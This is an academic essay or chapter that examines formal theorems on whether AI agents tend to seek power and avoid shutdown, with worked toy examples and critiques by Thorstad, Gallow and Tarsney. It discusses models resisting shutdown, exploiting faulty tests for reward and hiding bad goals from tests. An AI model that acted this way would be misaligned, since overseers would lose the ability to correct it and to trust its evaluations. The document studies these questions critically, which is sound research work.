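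In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize a set of assumptions they call preferentist: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and that aligning AI with one or more people means satisfying their preferences, added together if there are several people. They conclude that expected-utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, because agents can avoid exploitation without it and it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable or what reasons should shape them.

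"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers build tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences, which are consistent within a task but don't come from a single utility function. It also proposes that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, instead of anyone's raw preferences. The paper makes a strong case against the claim that every competent system must be a maximizer. It is weaker as a forecast, because showing that a safe design is possible doesn't show that developers under competitive pressure will choose it, or that further training will preserve it.

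### Does reinforcement learning supply the goal?

Reward looks like an obvious candidate for the content of the utility function. If training selects for high reward, perhaps the trained system will want reward. Alexander Turner's 2022 essay, which Levine cites, argues against this inference. A simple form of reinforcement learning updates a network's parameters $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

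Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely, $R$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A reward of 2 changes the parameters twice as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. The reward is just a multiplier in the training program, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it in any way.

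Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded action. If a coding model earns reward when it fixes a program, training strengthens the habits that led to the fix. A model that has never tried to alter the record of its own score has never been rewarded for it, so training has not given it that habit. Turner concludes that reward shapes a model's behavior without necessarily becoming the model's goal.

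Turner's point applies best to networks that training adjusts directly. Some other systems plan explicitly, by predicting the reward of each course of action and picking the highest, and those do aim at predicted reward. Even a network that training adjusts directly can learn to aim at reward if doing so brings more reward. Suppose a coding model can honestly solve 800 of 1,000 training tasks, and that 20 of the rest have faulty tests that accept a wrong program. A model that tries to write correct programs gets 800 rewards. One that tries to pass the tests by any means gets up to 820, so training favours it, provided that the model sometimes tries to exploit the faulty tests. A model that understands how developers train and grade it is more likely to try.

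A model could also earn 820 rewards by learning the trick as a habit limited to faulty tests. Whether it learned a habit or a desire for reward affects whether we should expect it to resist shutdown or accumulate resources. A model that wants high reward on its present task might cheat or try to stay on until the task ends, but it has little reason to accumulate resources for years. Anyone who predicts long-term accumulation has to show that training makes the model care about reward, or something else, well beyond the task.

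Bales notes that developers optimize systems in training environments, so a system should come closest to maximizing expected utility in situations similar to those. For example, reinforcement learning on long programming tasks penalizes a model that goes in circles, because it runs out of time and fails. This pushes the model towards consistency, but the pressure comes from the tasks and graders, so it does not directly settle the model's preferences among outcomes that no grader has scored.

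## Do power-seeking results hold for agents that are not optimal?

If training and competition bring AI systems only part of the way towards maximizing expected utility, a prediction about perfect maximizers is useful only if it also holds for agents that fall short. For power-seeking, researchers can check this using the theorems of Alexander Turner and his colleagues, which formalize Bostrom's claim that many different goals call for similar means. Researchers can keep the formal setting, replace the optimal agent with a worse one, and see whether the conclusion still follows. Luo and Chua would call this intra-model de-idealization.

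### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the original theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. At first they leave out rewards, so the model describes only what an agent can do.

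A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects the rewards of the states it passes through. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get starting from state $s$.

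Turner and colleagues measure power, the ability to achieve many different goals, by averaging the optimal value over reward functions drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step, which keeps the measure finite for agents that care about the distant future. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that leads directly to two places where the agent can settle has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and with three such places the power is 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking relative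 to another if it leads to states with more power.

The theorem depends on a symmetry in the environment. Suppose the agent can go left or right. The right side contains a copy of the left side if we can pair states on the left with states on the right so that swapping each pair turns every course of events available on the left into one available on the right. Now take any reward function that makes going left strictly better. If we swap the rewards of the paired states, going right becomes strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

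This is also where "most reward functions" gets its meaning. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that assign the same numbers to the states in any order. Going right "tends to be optimal" if the following holds for every $R$:

$$\left|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{right is better}\}\right| \;\ge\; \left|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{left is better}\}\right|.$$

An exact balance satisfies this condition, so "most" can mean half. If the right side also offers something extra of value, then in at least some orbits more reward functions lead the agent right than left. The count weights every reward function in an orbit equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some than others. If the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, however, every ordering of them is equally likely, so an agent with a random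 reward function is at least as likely to go right as left.

The shutdown result concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future ($\gamma = 1$), so only where they settle matters to them. Such agents provably tend not to settle in any one given state if others are available. A cleaning robot, for example, tends not to stay forever in one particular spot in a room, though it may pass through that spot. It can't pass through shutdown, because nothing comes after shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, most reward functions over game states make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

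The power-seeking results require the agent to care about the future. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ looks only at the next state, so if going left and going right each lead to one next state, it is equally likely to choose either, however many options lie beyond. Optimal agents also do not always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

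### Four end states and two kinds of noise

We can test the optimality assumption with a small example. An agent can press a button that permanently shuts it down (end state X), or leave the button alone and end in state A, B or C. The rewards of the four states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and only the final state's reward counts.

An optimal agent shuts down only if X has the highest of the four rewards. Each end state is equally likely to have it, so the agent stays on for 3/4 of reward functions. Counting within an orbit gives the same answer. The rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and X gets the 0.9 in 6 of them.

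Now let the agent make mistakes. A common model of a noisy chooser is the softmax rule, under which better options are more likely but none is certain. If the agent applies it to the four end states, it ends up in state $s$ with probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{R(s)/T}}{e^{R(X)/T}+e^{R(A)/T}+e^{R(B)/T}+e^{R(C)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise. Near zero, the agent almost always picks the best end state, and at very high temperatures it picks at random. The four probabilities always add up to 1, and the rewards come from the same distribution, so each end state has an average probability of 1/4. The agent therefore stays on with an average probability of 3/4 at every temperature.

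The noise could instead enter at the button. Suppose the agent correctly works out that staying on is worth $M$, the highest of the three rewards it could then reach, but chooses noisily between its two actions. It stays on with probability

$$P(\text{stay on}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(M-R(X))/T}}.$$

At high temperatures this is a coin toss. Averaging over rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the following figures.

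| Temperature $T$ | Noisy choice among the four end states | Noisy choice between the two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 61% |
| 1 | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 75% | 51% |

Whether the power-seeking result holds depends on how we relax the optimality assumption. The two noisy agents can also behave differently in a single case. If shutdown is worth 0.9 and the other end states are worth 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, an optimal agent shuts down. With $T$ at 0.5, the agent that is noisy about end states stays on 56% of the time, and the agent that is noisy about actions stays on 40% of the time.

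The agent's behavior also changes with noise in a way the constant 75% doesn't show. Without noise, three quarters of goals lead the agent to stay on every time, and the rest lead it to shut down every time. At a very high temperature, the agent has a 75% chance of staying on whatever its goal, because it is running in three of the four end states it picks from. This is a poor match for Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that an agent would stay on for the sake of its goal.

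An agent might also choose perfectly at the button but know that it will choose badly later. If it expects to land in A, B or C at random, staying on is worth the average of the three rewards, not the highest. With uniformly distributed rewards, it prefers to stay on for exactly half of reward functions, because it can't make use of the extra options.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent's limits change which option gives it more power. The environment has an astronomically large number of actions. One branch leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but only one is easy to find, and the agent can reach each of the other two only by taking one exact action. With uniformly distributed rewards, the second branch gives a perfectly informed agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it gives only 1/2 to an agent that will never find the hidden actions.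 Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows. By that measure, the perfectly informed agent would seek power by taking the second branch, and the limited agent by taking the first.

The conclusion is weaker when the agent faces the choice repeatedly. Suppose the agent passes the shutdown button at every step and has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake each time. An agent can usually correct its mistakes, but not this one. The probability that it is still running is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Over an endless future, any fixed chance of this mistake, however small, ends in shutdown, whereas an agent that never makes it can run forever. This is a singular limit, like that of the frictionless pendulum, and it matters for the shutdown result because that result concerns an endless future.

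The calculation is limited because people usually hold the off switch, so an AI system can't always shut itself down with one wrong move. If staying on required a long series of correct steps, such as copying itself to another computer without anyone noticing, mistakes would again make the system less likely to stay on, but they might not matter much if it only had to ignore an instruction.

### Agents that can pursue different outcomes

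Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* that the original proof requires a retargetable decision procedure, not an optimal agent. A procedure is retargetable if people could make it pursue a different outcome by changing some setting, such as the agent's utility function.

Following the swap argument, a procedure is retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes $A$ to a larger set $B$ if a single way of rearranging its settings turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If there are $n$ such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as favour $A$. This strengthens the 2021 result, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$.

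In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. They work out what several kinds of agent would do in each case, and the last column adds the average.

| How the agent chooses | Cases that favour survival | Ties | Cases that favour death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
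| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Softmax with $T = 1$ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |

The agent in the bottom row is a satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough. It favours survival in only two cases, but it never favours death. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same kind of tendency holds for an agent that considers a few outcomes at random and takes the best of them. More generally, they prove it for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

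An agent that tries to do as badly as possible avoids the ghost as often as one that tries to do well. The result is therefore robust to changes in how rational the agent is, but it also has little to do with rationality. All of the agents in the table choose among final outcomes and can bring about whichever one they choose, so comparing them can't show whether the conclusion holds for an agent that can't bring about the outcome it chooses. The example with four end states has the same limitation, since the 75% figure held only as long as the agent chose among end states.

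Turner and Tadepalli distinguish between retargeting an agent's actions and retargeting the outcomes it pursues. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by going down. An agent that people can retarget only between actions has four ways to die and one to live, so it tends to die. If they can retarget it across later outcomes, such as which room it ends up in, it tends to go down and live. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

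They consider retargetability over outcomes more worrying than retargetability over actions, but also more useful. That gives some reason to expect it in practice, since developers want systems that can finish many different tasks, and customers won't pay for a system that acts at random. It doesn't give reason to expect a system to be equally good at reaching every outcome. A coding assistant might reliably finish whatever program its user asks for and still be very bad at keeping itself running on someone else's server.

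Whether an agent can learn to reach an outcome depends on how capable its training method is. DQN, an older reinforcement-learning method, never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Because it never reached the other rooms, no choice of rewards could retarget it to them. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, could find them. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach any screen will leave the room for most reward functions. From such cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

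One explanation from 2022 was that trained agents were not dangerous at the time because they could not learn long enough sequences of actions. If that is right, good behaviour in a weak agent is poor evidence about how a strong one will behave, because the weak agent may be unable to misbehave.

This is close to a claim that agents meet Laymon's condition, under which a system's behaviour approaches the ideal behaviour as the system approaches the ideal. Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture, more precisely, that if a series of decision procedures comes ever closer to one with the power-seeking tendency, then under mild conditions every procedure beyond some point in the series has it too. For example, an algorithm that would find an optimal policy if it ran forever should already favour power after some long but finite time. The agent that passes the off button at every step isn't a counterexample,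 because its long-run chance of shutdown stays at 100% until its slips disappear completely, so it never gets closer to the ideal agent's. But it shows that agents can make fewer and fewer mistakes without meeting Laymon's condition.

### An agent that learned its goal in training

Retargeting describes what would happen if someone changed the goal. Developers, though, train a system in one particular way and need to know which goals that training could produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the model to those goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, that may differ from the reward function its developers used.

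"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

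Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. They assume that no reward is negative, that the agent never visited the shutdown state during training, and that it can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. The rewards of all the states it can now reach can therefore vary without affecting how well the goal fits the training.

The proof relies on the agent receiving the reward for shutdown only once, while it can receive the reward for a state repeatedly if it can keep returning there. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can settle in such a state at once. Its total discounted reward there is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ times the reward for a single visit. If the goal assigns a reward of 12 to shutdown and 1 to that state, the agent compares 12 with 10 and shuts down. With the two rewards swapped, it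 compares 1 with 120 and stays on. The swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original.

If there are $n$ places where this works, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three quarters for three places and 99% for 99. A place counts only if the agent can reach it soon enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than one. For a resting place, the limit is 21 extra steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 458 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. More places can therefore count when the agent is more patient, which can raise the fraction of goals that lead it to avoid shutdown.

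Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions that they would like others to relax:

- the agent learns a goal at all;
- it is equally likely to learn any goal in the compatible set;
- the environment has finitely many states and actions;
- rewards are never negative;
- the discount rate is high;
- the new situation is completely cut off from the training situations.

The model still assumes optimality, although the list omits it, because the agent pursues its learned goal perfectly in the new state as well as in the old ones. So this result relaxes the assumption about the goal but restores the optimality assumption that Turner and Tadepalli had dropped. Nobody has shown that a noisy agent with a goal from the compatible set avoids shutdown, although the four end states suggest that whether it does would depend on where the noise enters.

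The shutdown assumption also means that the theorem doesn't apply if developers train the agent on shutdown itself and it learns to accept it. The agent's goal then has to fit that behaviour too, so we can no longer freely swap the reward of the shutdown state, as the proof requires. The agent might still resist shutdown in a new situation, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

The assumption of a random choice from the compatible set is the most doubtful of the six. In CoinRun, almost any reward function that gave the right rewards in the visited states would fit the training, whatever rewards it gave elsewhere. A random member of that set would send the agent to arbitrary places in a new level, but the real agent ran to the end. Turner made this objection using a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, arguing that the assumption gives almost no probability to what trained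 networks actually do in new situations. Krakovna agreed that learning such a goal is a strong assumption that might not hold, and added that she hadn't meant the result to apply to language models. But she argued that we may still be able to predict that a system will tend to avoid shutdown, even if we can't predict its behaviour in general.

She has a point, since we can expect a stranger to want money without knowing what they will buy with it. But we base that expectation on experience of other people. In the theorem, the prediction depends on the random draw instead, and for CoinRun it is wrong.

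### Applying the theorems to trained systems

Turner now sharply criticizes applying his own theorems to trained networks. He argues that trained networks don't pursue reward, and he has written that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking work because he thinks describing goals as reward functions makes people worse at reasoning about real systems. He thinks better of the 2022 paper than of the original because it might at least apply to realistic agents. He hasn't concluded that power-seeking is unlikely, but he doesn't think the theorems supply the reason to expect it.

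In the original paper, Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the environment's state from the agent, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also said they didn't yet understand formally whether, when or why agents that seek power take it away from others. In their model, an agent gains power by keeping its own options open, which doesn't have to leave anyone else worse off.

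*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that agents that preserve their options might resist shutdown, because shutdown is an extreme loss of options, but argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not support the further claim of "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". An agent that declines to walk through a one-way door seeks power in the theorem's sense, but that is far from disempowering humanity.

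*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the three theorems describe tendencies across many possible objectives rather than facts about any one agent. Retargetability widens the class of decision rules covered, but the results still describe only tendencies. Whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all is, according to the paper, an open empirical question.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces the Markov decision process with a finite decision tree, in which an agent makes a limited number of choices and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. It finds that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth but has limited predictive value. Often none of an agent's options gives it more power than the others in a sense that would make that option the better choice for most goals, so knowing that agents seek power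 doesn't help us predict what it will do. A government post and a fortune, for instance, each make some goals easier and others harder. The paper argues that predictions become more reliable if an agent has a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

A change to the button example suggests why. Suppose an agent that stays on can still shut itself down later without losing any reward. Then staying on leaves all four end states open, so an optimal agent never does worse by it, whatever its goal. This conclusion doesn't require the symmetry argument or the assumption about how rewards are distributed. But the agent still has to recognize that waiting loses no reward and act on that. If it chooses between its two actions with enough noise, it presses the button about half the time, as before.

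## Do power-seeking results hold when the agent's goals are realistic?

An optimal agent can accept shutdown if its goals favour shutdown. In the example with four end states, an optimal agent with random rewards stays on 75% of the time. If nine in ten of the goals that training produces rank shutdown first when someone requests it, and the rest are random, an optimal agent stays on only 0.1 × 75% = 7.5% of the time.

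If training produces a goal that accepts shutdown with probability $q$, the agent stays on with probability

$$0.75\,(1-q).$$

This falls smoothly from 75% to zero as $q$ rises, without the sudden jump that occurs when an agent can slip at its off button. But the forecast depends heavily on $q$, which the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't supply. "Most" in those theorems means most orderings of the rewards, with every ordering weighted equally. Most faces of a die show less than five, but a loaded die may still usually land on five or six. Developers likewise train a system to make some orderings more likely than others.

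### Where would a distribution of goals come from?

The 75% figure treats the agent's goals as random. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers one way to define this. He represents an agent's final goals by its utility function over outcomes, and calls them randomly generated if they come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes must be as likely as the same utilities in a different order. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. And the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

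Tarsney chose these conditions to express ignorance about an agent's goals, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real systems are random. But a forecaster's ignorance isn't evidence about the training process. Someone who knows nothing about horses might give ten runners equal odds, though they shouldn't expect each one to win a tenth of the races.

Ignorance of the agent's goals also doesn't give us a single probability that it stays on, because the probability depends on how we divide up the outcomes it can care about. Suppose the agent can care whether it shuts down at once, after saving its work, or after leaving a note for its successor. There are now three ways to shut down and three ways to stay on, and the chance of staying on drops from 75% to 50%. If we instead divide staying on into 99 outcomes and leave shutdown as one, the chance rises to 99%.

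David Thorstad turns this into an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing only harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine places to settle and ordinary operation has three. By the same counting argument, the agent enters Dreamland for three quarters of its possible goals.

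If defenders of the theorem accept this, developers could solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they instead reply that a clever agent would see that different ways of counting sheep are much alike, they have stopped counting states and started making assumptions about what the agent cares about. The second reply is sensible, but we can then ask the same question about the states outside Dreamland, and the answer will again depend on the agent's goals.

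### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks which choices would be rational for a superintelligent agent with random desires. He assumes random desires for the sake of argument, although he thinks it fair to suspect that an agent trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task.

He first distinguishes the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. People often say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which could mean either that resources would be useful to it or that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second lets us predict behaviour, and whether it is true depends on the costs, risks and alternatives.

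In Gallow's model, the agent assigns a number $D(W)$ to each way the world could turn out, $W$. We draw these numbers independently, with the same average and with values above the average as likely as values equally far below it. The agent prefers act $A$ to act $B$ if

$$\sum_W \big(P_A(W) - P_B(W)\big)\,D(W) > 0,$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ if the agent does $A$. Because every $D(W)$ is as likely to be above average as below, the whole sum is as likely to be positive as negative. So in a single choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one act is seizing a power station and the other is watering the plants.

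This doesn't contradict the 75% figure. In any pair of the agent's four plans at the off button, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but three of the four begin by leaving the button alone. Gallow accepts this effect as a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In his example, an agent is offered a different prize each day until it takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent automatically gets the last one after turning down the rest, the probability that it waits on the first day is 90%.

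He finds two other biases. One is that, if the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with several possible results is an average over them, so it is usually near the middle, while an act with a certain result can give the agent what it wants most. The effect is modest. If one act has a certain result, another has two equally likely results and a third has four, and no result is possible under more than one act, the agent picks them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

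The agent is also often biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly take the first. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers, rather than always the first. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, two thirds of the time the best of the three possible results is one where it keeps them. Gallow calls this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

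None of the biases is a general drive to survive, gather resources or gain power. An agent that enhances its own intelligence may leave more to chance, since it can't know what it will choose afterwards. Gallow also describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random, it will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Having more choices can therefore conflict with surviving, but the game is designed to create that conflict. Outside the game, an agent usually has to survive to have any choices at all.

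The biases also only make some acts more likely than others, and every act may still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what AI systems will want, if they want anything.

### When can we rank options by power?

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power, and tries to find a true version of it. His agents are expected-utility maximizers with randomly generated goals. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two positions. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. Each must hold for every distribution over goals that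 meets his conditions.

The strength of the convergence depends on what "more powerful" means. He defines a position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from it.

| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to move away from each in every direction | Absolute |
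| Every lottery the other offers once we relabel the outcomes, and more | Weak |
| Every lottery the other offers once we relabel the outcomes, with room in every direction | Strict |

Suppose an agent can choose any of three outcomes but isn't certain to get the one it chooses. In one position it gets its choice 50% of the time, and in a stronger position 80% of the time. In both, the other two outcomes are equally likely. Any expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes prefers the stronger position.

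Gallow thinks results like this are uninteresting, because cost-free power is valuable only in the way that cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that the agent would take risks to gain power. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, the weaker position is worth 0.625 and the stronger one 0.85, so the agent would accept up to about a 26% risk of the worst outcome to move from the weaker position to the stronger one.

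He also argues that survival is a case of this kind. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent can get the same one by doing nothing. He admits this idealizes a little, but the idealization matters for shutdown. A system that ignores an order to shut down and then does nothing won't bring about the same future as one that obeyed, because people will react to the refusal.

Most real choices involve a trade-off, so neither position contains the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can cover these cases. In his construction with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. Another lets it favour one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of one half and the other three one sixth each.

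| The agent's goals | Expected utility of striking one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers a better chance of getting it. In general, the agent rules one out if the utilities of its two middling outcomes add up to more than those of its best and worst. If we draw the utilities uniformly, this happens exactly half the time, but other distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can make it happen almost always or almost never. So we can't say which position has more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

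The exception is a position close to absolute power, which is attractive whatever the agent wants because it lets the agent bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Even then, the agent's goals affect how much it will risk. Suppose its ordinary prospects are worth $u$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and a bid for near-absolute power succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. The agent makes the bid if $p$ is greater than about $u$. If its ordinary prospects are worth 0.95, it needs about a 95% chance of success, but if it finds nearly everything worthless and $u$ is 0.05, it needs only about 5%.

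Tarsney thinks his results would tell us much less about a world in which many agents hold each other in check.

### From wanting power to taking it

Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than the usefulness of power. He separates three claims that people run together.

- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
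- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Even Goal Realization needs some care. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that raising the probability of achieving the goal is only one possible account. But most of the dispute is about the two steps after Goal Realization.

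Thorstad wants money because it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily want to destroy every rival, since they may put at least modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Countries also fear retaliation, so their restraint is only partly evidence about their values.

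Agents with several goals can still be expected-utility maximizers, because the axioms don't limit how many things a utility function can include. A maximizer can therefore have scruples, but its behavior depends on how it weighs them against its other goals. Suppose an AI system assigns a loss of 1,000 to disempowering humanity and a gain of 1 to each extra factory. It would disempower humanity to gain 1,001 factories. If it assigned a loss of only 10, it would do so for 11. If the loss were 1,000 but the total value of factories levelled off at 500, it would never do so for factories.

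Thorstad calls the second of these failures, in which an agent cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, catastrophic underweighting. He uses "rapid swamping" for cases where a goal can grow until it outweighs even a large concern for people. A system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but it wouldn't be a threat. So evidence that training produces imperfect goals isn't enough to show that it produces catastrophic ones.

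He argues that shutdown avoidance, the subject of the theorems, would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that wanted to disempower them, but doesn't show that the system would want to. A defender could reply that people can turn the system off, so it can be safe from shutdown only if it controls them. This reply would work if controlling people were the best way to avoid shutdown. Gallow doubts that removing people would generally preserve an agent's options, because other agents also create choices for it.

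Thorstad also objects to swapping rewards. Suppose someone could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. Nobody would conclude that this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more possible crimes wouldn't make that more likely. The person learned their values, and the number of alternatives is weak evidence of how easily that learning could have gone wrong.

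The example is persuasive because we know a lot about how people turn out. We know less about how AI systems turn out, so a defender of the power-seeking results can accept the objection to counting and still ask which goals training actually produces.

### Could a small share of bad goals be enough?

Defenders don't have to claim that most goals are dangerous. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and that much lower chances could be too. If developers trained ten systems separately, and each had a 7.5% chance of staying on (the figure from the beginning of this section), the chance that at least one stayed on would be about 54%. That assumes their goals are independent, which is doubtful for systems trained in similar ways.

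This reply works well for Goal Pursuit, but it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if some of the bad goals are also extreme and the system could succeed. Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is compatible with a small probability that it is true. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. He thinks the policy attention this risk receives requires a correspondingly strong argument, whereas someone who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is intolerable will want a strong argument that the chance is lower.

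Training can also go wrong in ways that tests miss. One agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees quickly where they were abundant, and then deforested new places with fewer trees. Suppose 90% of trained goals accept shutdown in tests, but half of those behave like random goals instead in a new kind of situation. Then $q$ is 0.45 there, and the agent stays on 41% of the time. Treating the other goals as random is also an assumption, since whether the key collector would resist shutdown depends on whether it wants future keys.

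Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. As AI systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, he expects them to misgeneralize less, much as people do. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

That is evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task, since people who can explain why bribery is wrong sometimes take bribes. His point about wider training is better. For example, the CoinRun agent might have learned to pursue the coin if its training levels had put coins in different places.

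But developers can only simulate an opportunity for a system to take control of the world, and a capable system might recognize the simulation. Thorstad accepts that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them, which means tests could overestimate $q$ when the mistake matters most. The case for a low probability of catastrophe then depends on whether good behaviour in ordinary situations carries over to extraordinary ones, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

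### How extreme must the goals be?

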